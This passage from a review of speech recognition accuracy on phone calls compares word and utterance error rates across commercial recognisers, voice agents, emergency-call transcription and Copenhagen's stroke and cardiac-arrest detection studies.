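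Speech disabilities can involve the same disfluencies and imprecise articulation found in the York recordings. Wormald and Harrington cite research in which disfluencies significantly lowered recognition accuracy for people who stutter. Their own result on articulation suggests that systems would also perform poorly for a caller whose speech is slurred after a stroke, but this is an inference, because they measured how precisely young men speak in ordinary conversation.

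Wormald and Harrington's recordings also show how easily a few speakers can create the appearance of a group difference. The recogniser did better on the nine men from Punjabi families than on the four from white British families, but two of those four were Andy and Matthew, with their slack articulation. The researchers attribute errors to accent only for Jake, from Bradford. He shortened "the" almost to nothing, as many people in West Yorkshire do, and the recogniser misread his vowels.

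These gaps may be larger or smaller on phone calls. Those found by Scott and colleagues would probably persist, since a narrowband line preserves most of the acoustic differences between vowels. But their size also depends on whose calls the developers used to train the system, and a centre can only measure it by scoring its own recordings separately for each group of callers.

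## Tests on customer-service calls

Error rates measured on recorded customer-service calls are closer to what a company will see in practice than those measured with simulated phone lines or added noise, but researchers can rarely tell what caused a particular error. Recordings are also hard to get because real calls are full of names, addresses and account numbers. Most researchers therefore either use private recordings that they can't share or have the customer played by a person or a synthetic voice.

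### Real calls and published error rates

By 2020, research papers reported WERs of 2 to 4% on audiobooks and about 5% on the Switchboard phone conversations. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) doubted that commercial products came close to these rates on real calls. They worked at Johns Hopkins University, two Polish universities and Avaya, a call-centre software company. They ran three leading commercial recognisers on 50 call-centre calls, recorded at 8,000 samples a second, and on the public recordings that the research papers used. The table shows WER in per cent.

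| Recordings | Best published result | Three commercial recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (strangers) | 5 | 10.2 to 11.6 |
| CallHome (friends and family) | 9 | 15.9 to 18.6 |
| 50 call-centre calls | | 16.5 to 19.2 |

The commercial products made about twice as many errors as the published systems on the same recordings, so nearly half the gap between the well-known 5% error rate and the call-centre figures is unrelated to call centres. Szymański and colleagues give two reasons for the commercial products' higher error rate. Research teams usually extract the stretches of speech beforehand, while the commercial products received five-minute pieces and had to find the speech themselves. Research systems also learn which words are likely by training on conversations like those in the test, while a commercial product has to work for everyone.

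The call-centre calls were only slightly harder to transcribe than CallHome. Error rates ranged from 13.7%, for the best product on one set of insurance calls, to 23.3%, for the worst on telecommunications calls. Booking and telecommunications calls were the hardest, which the researchers link to the number of dates, amounts, places and product names in them. There were only about ten calls per line of business, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Customers were not consistently harder to transcribe than agents. One product had a WER of 21.0% on customers and 17.8% on agents, while another had 16.5% on both.

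For legal reasons, Szymański and colleagues did not release the calls or name the products, so nobody can repeat the test. The products have also changed a lot since then.

Error rates were far higher on an Arabic benchmark. For *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition*, Abo Obaidah, Za'ter and colleagues (2024) collected 132 hours of real calls between companies and their customers, with speakers from 13 countries and six dialect groups. Google's Chirp had the lowest WER, 48.9%, and the first large version of Whisper had the highest, 83.8%. Chirp got 22.4% of characters wrong, less than half its WER, so many of its wrong words were probably close to the right ones, and some may have been only different spellings.

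All five systems in that test are now old, but dialect is still a problem. The newer systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested also did badly on Emirati Arabic.

### Calls to a banking agent in five languages

*MU-BENCH* gives more recent figures on phone audio. Its callers, native speakers of five languages, used their own phones to call an AI banking agent, each playing a fictional customer who was frustrated, polite, casual or overly detailed. Fifty calls per language gave 4,270 caller turns, averaging 4.3 seconds. One professional annotator transcribed each call and a second corrected the transcript. Li and Ray then sent every turn to six commercial recognisers as a separate 8 kHz file and told each recogniser which language to expect. The table shows the utterance error rate (UER), the percentage of turns with a serious error.

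| Recogniser (batch) | English | Spanish | Turkish | Vietnamese | Mandarin | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chirp 3 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 32.9 | 11.9 |
| Microsoft Azure Speech | 2.8 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 22.1 | 31.2 | 17.0 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 4.8 | 10.5 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 34.8 | 17.3 |
| xAI Grok | 5.8 | 20.2 | 27.3 | 34.3 | 42.5 | 26.0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Mini Transcribe | 4.0 | 17.7 | 22.8 | 40.1 | 51.2 | 27.2 |
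| Deepgram Nova-3 | 3.9 | 11.9 | 20.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 | 28.0 |

In English, every recogniser got between 2.8% and 5.8% of turns seriously wrong, so a bank with only English-speaking callers would gain little by switching. The overall ranking mostly reflects the other languages. Deepgram's recogniser came third in English but last overall, and its failures on half the Vietnamese and Mandarin turns worsened its average.

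Mandarin was the hardest language for all six, largely because of names, codes and other requested values. Callers supplied such a value in about half of the Mandarin turns, compared with 29% of the English ones. On the remaining turns, the average UER was 27% in Mandarin and 31% in Vietnamese, so ordinary Mandarin speech was the easier of the two. The average over all Mandarin turns was about 41%, which allows a rough estimate of the rate *x* on turns that supplied a value:

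$$0.5\,x+0.5\times 27\approx 41\quad\Rightarrow\quad x\approx 55\%$$

Even this may overstate the recognisers' accuracy. Many Chinese names sound the same but use different characters, such as 羽凡 and 宇凡 (both *Yǔfán*). Li and Ray's scoring is meant to accept either version, since nobody could tell them apart by ear. But a bank that looks up customers by their written names would still fail to find the person if the recogniser chose the wrong characters.

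Turns that supplied a value had a lower WER than the others but a much higher UER. If a caller reads out a ten-digit account number and the recogniser gets one digit wrong, the WER is only 10%, but the number is useless. If another caller says "yeah go ahead please" and the transcript reads "yes go ahead", the WER is 50%, but the agent still does the right thing. A recogniser can get many words in ordinary conversation wrong without consequences, but every digit of an account number matters. People may slow down when they read out a number, which would help explain the lower WER.

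The effect of a value on UER varied by recogniser. Google's UER rose from 6.4% on ordinary turns to 17.7% on turns with a value, while ElevenLabs' was 16.6% on both. ElevenLabs was therefore slightly better than Google on turns with a value, but much worse on ordinary turns.

*MU-BENCH* has no wideband version of the same calls, so it can't show how many of the errors are due to the phone line. It probably understates the error rate of a live service, because Li and Ray removed turns that the annotators found unintelligible, which a bank can't do. Annotators also marked where each turn started and ended, whereas a live service uses voice activity detection, which is less accurate. The callers had no real money at stake. Ray works for Sierra, which sells voice agents, but none of the six recognisers is Sierra's.

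### How well the utterance error rate matches human judgement

A language model decides which turns count as seriously wrong in *MU-BENCH*, so the results depend on whether it judges as people would. Li and Ray checked this on 1,847 transcripts of 300 turns. One native speaker per language rated each transcript without knowing which company's recogniser had produced it. They measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

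$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of transcripts on which the judge and the people agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags an error. Chance agreement gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1.

The correction matters because serious errors were rare. People flagged 263 of the 1,847 transcripts, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them 86% of the time. The language model found 76% of the 263, and 86% of its own flags were right. That comes to about 62 misses and 33 false alarms, or agreement on 94.9% of transcripts. Chance agreement would be 76.7%, so

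$$\kappa=\frac{0.949-0.767}{1-0.767}\approx 0.78$$

For comparison, Li and Ray flagged every transcript that still had a word error after normalisation. This caught 95% of the serious errors, but more than half of the flags were false alarms. Kappa was 0.53 with normalisation and 0.10 without it.

The comparison of 0.78 with 0.53 somewhat overstates UER's advantage, because treating any difference as a failure is the crudest way to use WER. When the researchers instead chose the WER threshold that best fitted the human ratings, WER's kappa rose to 0.67, still below UER's 0.78.

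The judge also flagged fewer transcripts than people did (about 234 against 263), so the published UERs may be a little low. The normalisation step can hide errors too, because a language model rewrites each transcript while looking at the correct answer. It turned 12 of the 263 seriously wrong transcripts into correct ones. Scoring the raw text instead changed no company's UER by more than 0.6 points.

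Each language had only one rater, so agreement between two raters could not be measured. Agreement between the raters and the judge was also lower in English and Spanish (kappa around 0.7) than in Vietnamese and Mandarin (kappa above 0.8).

### Streaming and batch

A streaming recogniser has less context to work from than a batch one, so it should make more errors. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), a comparison of commercial products, found a significantly higher error rate for streaming. In *MU-BENCH*, Li and Ray found the same for two of the three companies whose recognisers they tested both ways.

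| Company | UER, batch | UER, streaming | Median wait, batch | Median wait, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 11.9% | 16.3% | 734 ms | 646 ms |
| Microsoft | 17.0% | 19.0% | 315 ms | 242 ms |
| OpenAI | 27.2% | 24.1% | 661 ms | 610 ms |

The wait is the time from the end of the caller's speech to the finished transcript. With Google, streaming shortened the wait by less than a tenth of a second and raised UER by more than four points, so a voice agent that handles one short turn at a time might do better with batch recognition. The median understates how much Microsoft's customers gain from streaming, because the slowest 5% of transcripts took over a second with batch recognition and at least 431 ms with streaming.

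Individual transcripts are less stable than these averages. When Li and Ray sent identical audio twice, OpenAI returned a different transcript 45% of the time and ElevenLabs 20% of the time, although UER changed by at most 0.4 points. Adding a second of silence to the start of a turn changed 18% to 37% of transcripts, depending on the company, again with little effect on UER. An engineer who reruns a call through the recogniser to investigate a complaint may therefore not get the transcript that caused it.

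### Names, numbers and addresses

A long value is much more likely to contain an error than a single digit is. If a recogniser gets each digit right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets all *n* digits right with probability

$$P=p^{\,n}$$

| Accuracy per digit | Ten-digit phone number fully right | Sixteen-digit card number fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
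| 99% | 90.4% | 85.1% |
| 98% | 81.7% | 72.4% |

One extra error in every hundred digits thus spoils about nine more phone numbers in every hundred.

Real errors aren't fully independent, because a bad line or an unfamiliar accent affects several digits at once. The formula therefore underestimates the share of phone numbers that a recogniser gets fully right. In the extreme case, a recogniser might get every digit wrong for one caller in fifty and every digit right for the rest. It would then get 98% of digits right and also 98% of full phone numbers.

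In practice the formula works fairly well. Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceCodeBench*, had 85 people read out 300 workplace messages containing 1,482 exact values, such as order numbers, amounts and email addresses. They ran the recordings through 19 recogniser configurations. The best one got 91.8% of the values right. With an average of 4.94 values per recording, independence would predict that every value was right in

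$$0.918^{4.94}\approx 66\%$$

of recordings. The actual figure was 68.7%. Nearly a third of the messages therefore contained at least one wrong value, even with the best recogniser available.

Word error rate was a poor guide to which recogniser did best:

| Recogniser | WER | Values right | Recordings with every value right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro, batch | 4.3% | 84.5% | 50.3% |
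| Google Chirp 3, batch | 5.8% | 88.8% | 60.3% |
| OpenAI gpt-live-transcribe, streaming | 5.9% | 91.8% | 68.7% |
| Deepgram Nova-3, batch | 8.2% | 90.9% | 68.7% |

AssemblyAI's recogniser had the lowest word error rate (WER) but came twelfth in the share of values it got exactly right. Across all 19 configurations, the rank correlation between WER and that share was only −0.28, where −1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly.

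That correlation depends a lot on how the researchers counted errors. In the first version of *VoiceCodeBench*, with 12 configurations and an ordinary WER, it was −0.73. For the second version, Baumgartner and colleagues accepted both "two one two" and "212" as correct and added seven configurations. The new WER is fairer, but because the correlation changed so much, it is weak evidence that WER and exact values are unrelated in general. The individual reversals in the table are more convincing evidence.

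The 19 configurations together got 93.7% of numbers, amounts, dates and measurements right, but addresses were much harder. The median configuration got 63.1% of email addresses, 55.0% of postal addresses and 46.8% of web addresses right, where a missing dot or hyphen is enough to make the value wrong. The speakers read carefully, often said the symbols aloud, and were not on a phone line, so accuracy would probably be lower for callers giving an address from memory.

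Ray and Barres (2026), in *τ-Elicitation*, tested whole voice agents instead of recognisers. In each of 200 simulated calls, an agent had to obtain one missing value from a cooperative caller with a synthetic voice, and could ask the caller to spell or confirm it. They ran every call in three versions: a regular one, one with noise and lost audio, and one in which the caller interrupted. The table shows how often an agent stored the exact value in all three.

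| Value | Exactly right in all three versions |
|---|---|
| Date | 60% |
| Phone number | 47% |
| Time | 43% |
| Person's name | 30% |
| Code | 25% |
| Address | 10% |
| Email address | 8% |
| Drug name | 2% |

An agent that did the same task by exchanging text with the caller got all 200 values right. Two people reviewed 90 failed calls and attributed 81 of the failures to the agent, and at least 42 of those 81 to transcription.

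Ray and Barres point out that the values at the top of the table have a fixed format. A recogniser has only twelve candidates for a muffled month. Drug names also come from a limited list, but the agents didn't have it. A pharmacy could supply one, so it could probably do better than 2%.

Each agent also did between 15 and 28 points better with its best caller voice than with its worst. The agents got 75% of individual values right, and calls that required three values succeeded 53% of the time. If errors were independent, only 42% of those calls would have succeeded, so here errors did cluster in the same calls.

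### Wrong routes

Many service lines start by asking "How can I help you?" and send the caller to a department based on the answer. The program that does this, a call router, compares the words in the transcript with the words earlier callers used for each department. If the caller says "I lost my card and need a new one", the words "lost", "card" and "new" are all associated with the same department, so the call goes to the right place even if the recogniser gets one of them wrong.

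Call routing can remain fairly accurate even when the transcript is poor. In the late 1990s, engineers tested a router on calls to a financial services company. Given perfect transcripts, it passed 10.2% of calls to a human operator and routed 93.8% of the rest correctly. With machine transcripts that had a word error rate of 23%, accuracy fell by only about four points.

Recognition errors can misroute a call when they remove the one word that distinguishes two departments. *Bootstrapping Multilingual Intent Models via Machine Translation for Dialog Automation* (2018) describes Spanish service requests with a word error rate of 33.2%, where 60% of the turns contained an error. Most substitutions, such as "problema" for "problemas", were harmless to a program that only needs the topic. But the recogniser also turned "cuenta" (account) into "fuenta", which is not a word, and "HBO" into "yo"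 (I). If a caller asks to cancel HBO, the transcript then contains no reference to television. One-word answers such as "billing" carry the same risk because the router has no other words to use.

Recognition errors do more harm to programs that need details as well as a topic than to those that need only the topic. *Towards Understanding Spontaneous Speech* reports an older experiment in which researchers ran the same speech through a recogniser with different settings. The share of concepts the system extracted correctly rose almost linearly with the share of words it recognised correctly. Better recognition therefore improved understanding, at least in a system whose parts were designed to work together.

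### Failed identity checks and repeated questions

Once the call reaches the right place, the agent usually has to establish who is calling. *EVI* (2022) is a set of spoken identity checks in which the system asks for a postcode, a full name and a date of birth, with up to three attempts at each. The system searches the customer database for the exact postcode and compares the other answers with the records it finds. If the recogniser gets one letter of the postcode wrong, the search returns the wrong people or nobody.

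Asking again helps if errors are random. With an invented success rate of 80% per attempt, three independent attempts would give

$$1-0.2^3=99.2\%$$

If a surname isn't in the recogniser's vocabulary, or the recogniser handles the caller's accent badly, it is likely to fail each time the caller answers. The caller then hears the same question three times and is either put in the queue for a human or cut off.

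*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three voice agents on 278 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company, using synthetic callers and narrowband G.711 audio. The agents completed 31 to 51% of the tasks when callers had American accents and a quiet line, and 26 to 38% with varied accents, noise, lost audio and interruptions. Failed identity checks were the main obstacle. The agents had to verify callers before handling their requests, but got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter. Some agents stopped responding after several failed attempts.

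Ray and colleagues compare these results with the 85% that GPT-5 achieved on the same tasks in writing. Mishearing accounts for only part of that gap. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason at length before answering, completed 54%, barely more than the best voice agent on a quiet line. The researchers also examined 91 failed calls on tasks that either text models or most voice agents on a quiet line had completed. They attributed 26 of the failures to transcription errors and 29 to faulty reasoning by the agent.

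*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) measured the link between transcription and task success more directly. Seven of the voice agents tested used a separate speech recogniser, so their transcripts could be scored. Across these seven, the share of names, dates and codes transcribed correctly correlated strongly with the share of tasks completed (*r* = 0.93). Agents that transcribed less than 70% of these terms correctly completed 37% of their tasks, compared with 60% for the others.

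The comparison covered only seven agents, and they differed in more than their recognisers. Two used the same recogniser, Deepgram's Nova-3, with different language models. The one with the larger model completed 61% of tasks and the other 47%. A company could therefore gain as much from a better language model as from a better recogniser, at least over some of this range.

Tests with a French accent give stronger evidence that transcription matters, because only the voice changes and the agent stays the same. The accent lowered task completion by an average of 10 points for the seven agents with a separate recogniser. Three other agents used a single speech-to-speech model with no intermediate transcript, and none became significantly less accurate. Adding coffee-shop noise to the accent raised the average loss to 19 points for the seven agents, while the average for the other three stayed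 within five points.

### Wrong amounts and accidental agreements

Sometimes the agent acts on the wrong value while the call continues smoothly. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, tested agents that negotiate freight prices with trucking companies. They played three agents 47 recorded lines, all by one speaker and in the G.711 phone format. Two agents used Deepgram's recogniser, and the third used GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that processes speech directly.

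| Agent | WER | Error rate on amounts of money |
|---|---|---|
| Pipecat, with Deepgram | 6.0% | 13.0% |
| LiveKit, with Deepgram | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-Live | 1.5% | 2.9% |

In one line, the trucker corrects himself, saying "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". Deepgram's recogniser dropped the "five hundred" in 20 of 26 calls. Twelve of the agents' replies revealed which amount they were using, and 11 of those used 18,000. GPT-Live used 18,500 in all seven replies that revealed an amount. This test covers one sentence in one voice, so it gives little evidence of how often such mistakes occur. They can go unnoticed, as here, because 18,000 pesos is a reasonable price and nothing in the transcript would have prompted the agent to ask again.

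A correct transcript can also lead to the wrong action. Popoca Moran and colleagues also had the trucker say "ok" or "uh-huh" while the agent was still talking, as people do to show they are listening. The two agents with a separate recogniser almost always stopped speaking, and in 5 of their 30 calls they recorded the remark as acceptance of the deal. In one of these calls, the trucker had asked for 18,000 pesos. He said "ok" when the agent had only got as far as "I can raise the offer to sixteen...", and the agent registered an agreement at 16,500. The recogniser had transcribed the "ok" correctly, but the conversation log contained the agent's whole planned speech, including a closing question the trucker never heard.

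## Transcription and triage studies on emergency calls

Very few studies have published error rates for current recognisers on real emergency calls. The clearest recent figures, from Bergen in Norway, show much higher error rates than those for English customer-service calls. Other teams have measured triage instead, by giving machine transcripts to a program that looks for signs of one condition, such as a stroke, and comparing its results with the call handlers' judgments. In Copenhagen, such programs identified more of the patients who had the condition than the call handlers did, although the studies don't report how accurate the transcripts were.

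### A Norwegian recogniser on real calls

Helse Bergen, a public hospital trust, is developing software to estimate a patient's risk of stroke during a call to Norway's medical emergency number, 113. Part of the software analyses what people say, so it needs a transcript. The trust's *Artificial Intelligence Support in Medical Emergency Calls (AISMEC)* explains that ordinary speech recognisers aren't good enough because the calls are full of names, addresses and medical terms, and also contain noise, crying and shouting.

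In *Automatic Transcription of Norwegian Medical Emergency Calls*, Persia, Lundervold and colleagues fine-tuned NB-Whisper, a version of Whisper adapted to Norwegian. They used 450 recordings of emergency calls with manual transcripts, cut into 30-second pieces. On nine test files, the word error rate fell from 83% to 78%.

NB-Whisper does very well on easier material, with WERs of 2.2% and 6.6% on two standard sets of people reading aloud (Kummervold, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2024, *Whispering in Norwegian*). On the emergency calls, a model from the same family transcribed a call handler's greeting as "hei lille president telefon" ("hi little president telephone") before fine-tuning and as "hei det er medisinsk nødtelefon" ("hi, this is the medical emergency line") afterwards. In another call excerpt, the original model's transcript had a plain "yes" to a question about pain, while the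 fine-tuned model's transcript showed the caller wavering between yes, no and maybe, which a call handler would want to know.

These examples are encouraging, but a gain of five points on nine files could easily be chance. Suppose that the improvement varied from file to file with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure, since the poster on which Persia and colleagues present the work gives only the averages). The standard error of the average improvement would be

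$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{9}}\approx 3.3\ \text{points}$$

and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 points worse to 13 points better.

The anonymised transcripts are also a problem for training. To protect patients, transcribers replaced personal details with placeholders such as {DATE} and {ID}. A recogniser trained on these transcripts learns to output {ID} when a caller reads out five digits, instead of transcribing the digits. In one of their two training phases, Persia and colleagues used transcripts with the details left in, which should have helped.

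Placeholders can also distort the score. If the reference transcript has {ID} where the caller said five digits, a recogniser that writes all five correctly is charged with one substitution and four insertions against a single reference word, which is a WER of 500% for that part of the call. If the nine test transcripts contained placeholders, some of the 78% is due to the scoring, but placeholders wouldn't explain errors such as "little president".

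No later figure seems to be public. In 2025, Helse Bergen described the recogniser as finished, tested and better than standard models, and said an article was planned. The OsloMet profile of Emil Iversen, the project's doctoral candidate, lists publications up to 2026, including a study of how often Bergen's call handlers suspect a stroke, but none on speech recognition. The list may be incomplete.

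### Spanish 911 calls and a Romanian prototype

A 2008 American experiment did much better on real calls with far older technology. *NineOneOne* describes a system that Nallasamy, Black and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University were developing to help English-speaking dispatchers with Spanish-speaking callers. They had 75 transcribed 911 calls in which an interpreter spoke Spanish with the caller. They trained the acoustic part of a recogniser on 50 of the calls, about four hours of speech, and tested it on 15 others, about one hour.

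The recogniser got 76.5% of the words right. Nallasamy and colleagues had planned to develop special techniques for stressed speech and mixed dialects, and were surprised that they didn't seem to need them.

The test was easier than a live call because the researchers left out turns in which people talked over each other and marked by hand where each turn began and ended. The Spanish speech also apparently included the interpreter's side, which was presumably calmer than the caller's. Still, after training on four hours of calls from the right setting, a 2008 recogniser reached an accuracy that many products would have struggled to match on such calls without similar training data.

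Romanian engineers later built a prototype for their country's emergency number, 112. It transcribes the call as it happens, searches the text for keywords and shows suggestions to the operator. They trained the recogniser on audio sampled 8,000 times a second, including more than 150 hours they collected from over 200 volunteers, mostly university students. The recogniser's word error rate was between 3% and 6%, depending on the test set.

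Those test sets consisted of high-quality recordings with little noise and contained no emergency calls, so the result shows only that the recogniser handles Romanian well at a phone's sampling rate. The engineers also tried simulated emergency conversations in the laboratory and found that more training data gave much better transcripts, but they reported no error rate for these conversations.

Other researchers have made their own collections of emergency speech. *Real-Time Multimodal Cognitive Assistant for Emergency Medical Services* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a small version of Whisper lowered its WER on such a collection from 13.3% to 12.2%. The scripted conversations that Jin and colleagues recorded are similar. Results like these can help an engineer choose between recognisers, but they may poorly predict performance on real calls. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposal for triaging emergency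 calls from Caribbean speakers, cites evidence from speech emotion recognition, where software was right 63% of the time in the laboratory and 45.6% of the time on real emergency calls.

### Police radio

Police radio is a better-documented case of urgent speech over a poor channel. Unlike on a phone call, the speakers are trained professionals who talk one at a time and use set phrases and codes. For *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024), researchers in Chicago collected about 62,000 transmissions with manual transcripts, totaling 46 hours, and used 33 of those hours for training.

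| Transcription of Chicago police radio | WER |
|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, without fine-tuning | 50.8% |
| Best recogniser without fine-tuning (NVIDIA's Parakeet) | 47.5% |
| NVIDIA Conformer, fine-tuned on police radio | 27.3% |
| Typical difference between human transcribers | 25.9% to 28.9% |

The human figures aren't strictly comparable with the recognisers', because people heard long stretches of audio and the recognisers were given one transmission at a time. They do show how bad the audio is, and transcribers marked at least one passage as unintelligible in about 13% of the transmissions. A recogniser can't reasonably be expected to reach a 5% error rate on recordings where two careful people disagree on about one word in four.

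Without fine-tuning, the recognisers had most trouble with digits and code words. Whisper's most common confusions included "twenty" for "two" and "fifty" for "five", which could send a patrol car to the wrong house. Some of these may be formatting errors. If an officer says "two two five" and Whisper writes 225, a program that converts the figures back into words may produce "two twenty-five". After fine-tuning, the Conformer mostly confused small words such as "the" and "a", though it still sometimes wrote "six" for "two".

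Fine-tuning roughly halved the error rate in Chicago but lowered it by only five points in Bergen. The amount of training data probably doesn't explain this difference. If the 450 Norwegian recordings were about as long as a typical emergency call in Copenhagen (under three minutes), they would total about 20 hours, not far below Chicago's 33. It may have mattered more that the Chicago transcripts kept every number and street name. Chicago's radio traffic is also more repetitive, with the same call signs and acknowledgements occurring thousands of times.

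The gain carried over to other parts of the city. The researchers kept two of the eleven dispatch zones out of the training data, and the WER on calls from those zones was about 30%, close to the overall result. Nobody knows yet whether the gain would hold for another police force.

### Why so few results on real calls exist

The Chicago researchers could build their collection because anyone with a receiver can listen to police radio, and a public website archives it. But emergency calls are usually confidential and often contain health information. In Copenhagen, European data-protection law prevented researchers from transcribing medical helpline calls by hand, so they had no human transcripts from which to calculate WER.

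The Bergen project shows how much work it takes to get permission to use call recordings. Its protocol, Helse Bergen's *AI-supported decision making in emergency medical calls using speech recognition*, describes letters that gave about 1,000 stroke patients a chance to opt out. The researchers also need callers without a stroke for comparison. They select 3,000 from the records of about 25,000 people who called in 2022, without being allowed to listen to the recordings. They retrieve the audio for these 3,000 only after sending them letters too. The protocol also rules out cloud services for transcription, which excludes any commercial recogniser that runs only on its maker's servers. In September 2025, the team asked to extend the project to the end of 2027, partly because of trouble extracting the data.

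Transcription is slow and expensive. The Chicago team downloaded about 80,000 hours of police radio and transcribed 46 of them. Its own transcribers had to work in a secure computer environment, and the team advised them to stop if the content upset them.

Students on the Bergen project fine-tuned Whisper on simulated emergency calls and found that correcting its drafts took noticeably less time than typing everything. But a word error rate calculated from corrected drafts may be too low, because people overlook some of the draft's errors, as the York linguists did.

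### How the Copenhagen programs work

Copenhagen's emergency medical service has tested software from Corti, a Danish company, for detecting strokes and cardiac arrests from emergency calls. A speech recogniser transcribes each call, and a classifier then flags transcripts that suggest the relevant condition.

The stroke version is the better documented of the two. Its recogniser takes phone audio at 8,000 samples a second and writes the transcript letter by letter. The developers trained it on 3,811 calls to the emergency number 112, totalling 173 hours, that people had transcribed for an earlier project.

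The classifier then checks which words and short letter sequences from a fixed list occur in the transcript, mostly ignoring where they occur. Five small neural networks each turn the results into a score, and the program flags the call as a stroke if the combined score passes a threshold.

Lowering the threshold catches more strokes but also flags more calls that don't involve one. Researchers therefore report both recall (the share of stroke calls that the program flags, which doctors call sensitivity) and precision (the share of flagged calls that involve a stroke).

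### Strokes on the medical helpline

The stroke study used calls to Copenhagen's medical helpline, 1813, which is for people who can't wait for their own doctor but whose lives aren't in danger. Only one call in 400 concerned a stroke, so call handlers rarely get one and may not consider the possibility. The researchers developed the program on calls from 2015 to 2020, tested it on calls from 2021 and checked its answers against the national stroke registry.

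The program had a recall of 63.0%, compared with 52.7% for the call handlers, and a precision of 24.9%, compared with 17.1%. For every 1,000 strokes, that works out as follows:

| | Call handlers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes found | 527 | 630 |
| Strokes missed | 473 | 370 |
| False alarms | about 2,600 | about 1,900 |

The program was better on both measures. With a lower threshold, it could have found around 73% of the strokes and still had higher precision than the call handlers.

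The researchers couldn't calculate a WER, so they tried several recognisers and chose the one that led to the best stroke detection. Their own recogniser did slightly better than Whisper on that test, perhaps because Whisper handled the noise and medical vocabulary less well. They argue that WER could have been misleading anyway, because a recogniser that misses only "haemorrhage" and "thrombolysis" gets a low WER, but the stroke may then go undetected.

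To see which words the program relied on, the researchers removed one word at a time from the transcripts and measured how the score changed. Words for stroke and its symptoms, such as "blood clot" and "double vision", raised the score. So did "suddenly", as well as "left", "right" and "side", since a stroke often affects one side of the body.

The word "ambulance" also raised the score. Callers to this line rarely need an ambulance, so the word often means that the call handler already suspects something serious. The program therefore partly detects the call handler's judgement, and the researchers stress that it depends on a skilled person asking the right questions. Its recall of 63.0% would probably fall if a machine asked the questions.

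The comparison is also slightly unfair to the call handlers. They got credit for recognizing a stroke only if they chose the stroke category and sent an ambulance with the right priority. A nurse who quickly sent an ambulance for "sudden weakness" under another category would be counted as missing the stroke.

### Cardiac arrests in past calls

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, and the patient needs chest compressions within minutes. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to give them. For *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran Corti's software on 108,607 emergency calls that Copenhagen received in 2014. In 918 of these calls, the dispatcher had a chance to recognise a cardiac arrest.

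The program recognised 84.1% of the cardiac arrests, and the dispatchers recognised 72.5%. The program's median time to recognise one was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. Its precision was lower, at 20.9% compared with 33.0%, so about four in five of its alarms were false. The paper does not report a word error rate.

The two sets of recognised arrests overlap almost completely:

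| | Program recognised it | Program missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised it | 655 | 10 |
| Dispatcher missed it | 117 | 136 |

The program thus recognised 98% of the arrests that dispatchers recognised, but only 46% of those they missed. For a centre that wants help with the arrests its staff overlook, the 46% is more informative than the 84.1%. The program may agree with dispatchers partly because it processes both sides of the call. Once a dispatcher starts to explain chest compressions, the transcript contains strong evidence of a cardiac arrest, and the 2019 study scored the program's output at the end of the recording.

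Still, 117 patients is a lot. Compared with the calls that dispatchers recognised, the caller in these calls was less often beside the patient, the dispatcher had less often asked whether the patient was conscious, and bystanders had more often seen the collapse. Seeing the collapse may have made recognition harder, because a patient who has just collapsed may gasp for a while, and a caller can mistake gasping for breathing.

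Another team found a similar advantage in speed. In its study of 851 cardiac-arrest calls, summarised by Puticiu, Pop and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2025), a program recognised 36% of the arrests within the first minute, while dispatchers recognised 25%. But the evidence base is small. ILCOR's *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA recognition ScR 2024 data tables* (2024), part of a review for the international committee on resuscitation, lists only four studies that used machine learning to help dispatchers recognise an arrest.

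### The randomised trial

A program that recognizes cardiac arrest better than dispatchers on old recordings helps patients only if dispatchers act on its alerts. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the effect of such alerts on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. The program analyzed each call as it happened and updated its estimate of whether the patient was in cardiac arrest every second. Whenever it flagged a suspected cardiac arrest, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an on-screen alert or hid it.

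The trial randomised 5,242 calls, most of which turned out not to be cardiac arrests. After these and some other exclusions, such as repeat calls about the same patient, 654 confirmed arrests remained.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
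| Dispatcher started instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so the gap between the two recognition rates could be due to chance. Puticiu and colleagues cite the rates as support for the software without mentioning that possibility.

Over all the calls it processed, the program's recall was 85.0%, nearly the same as on the 2014 recordings, while the dispatchers' recall was 77.5%. Its alerts came about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised the arrest. If the dispatchers who saw the alerts had followed every one, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed.

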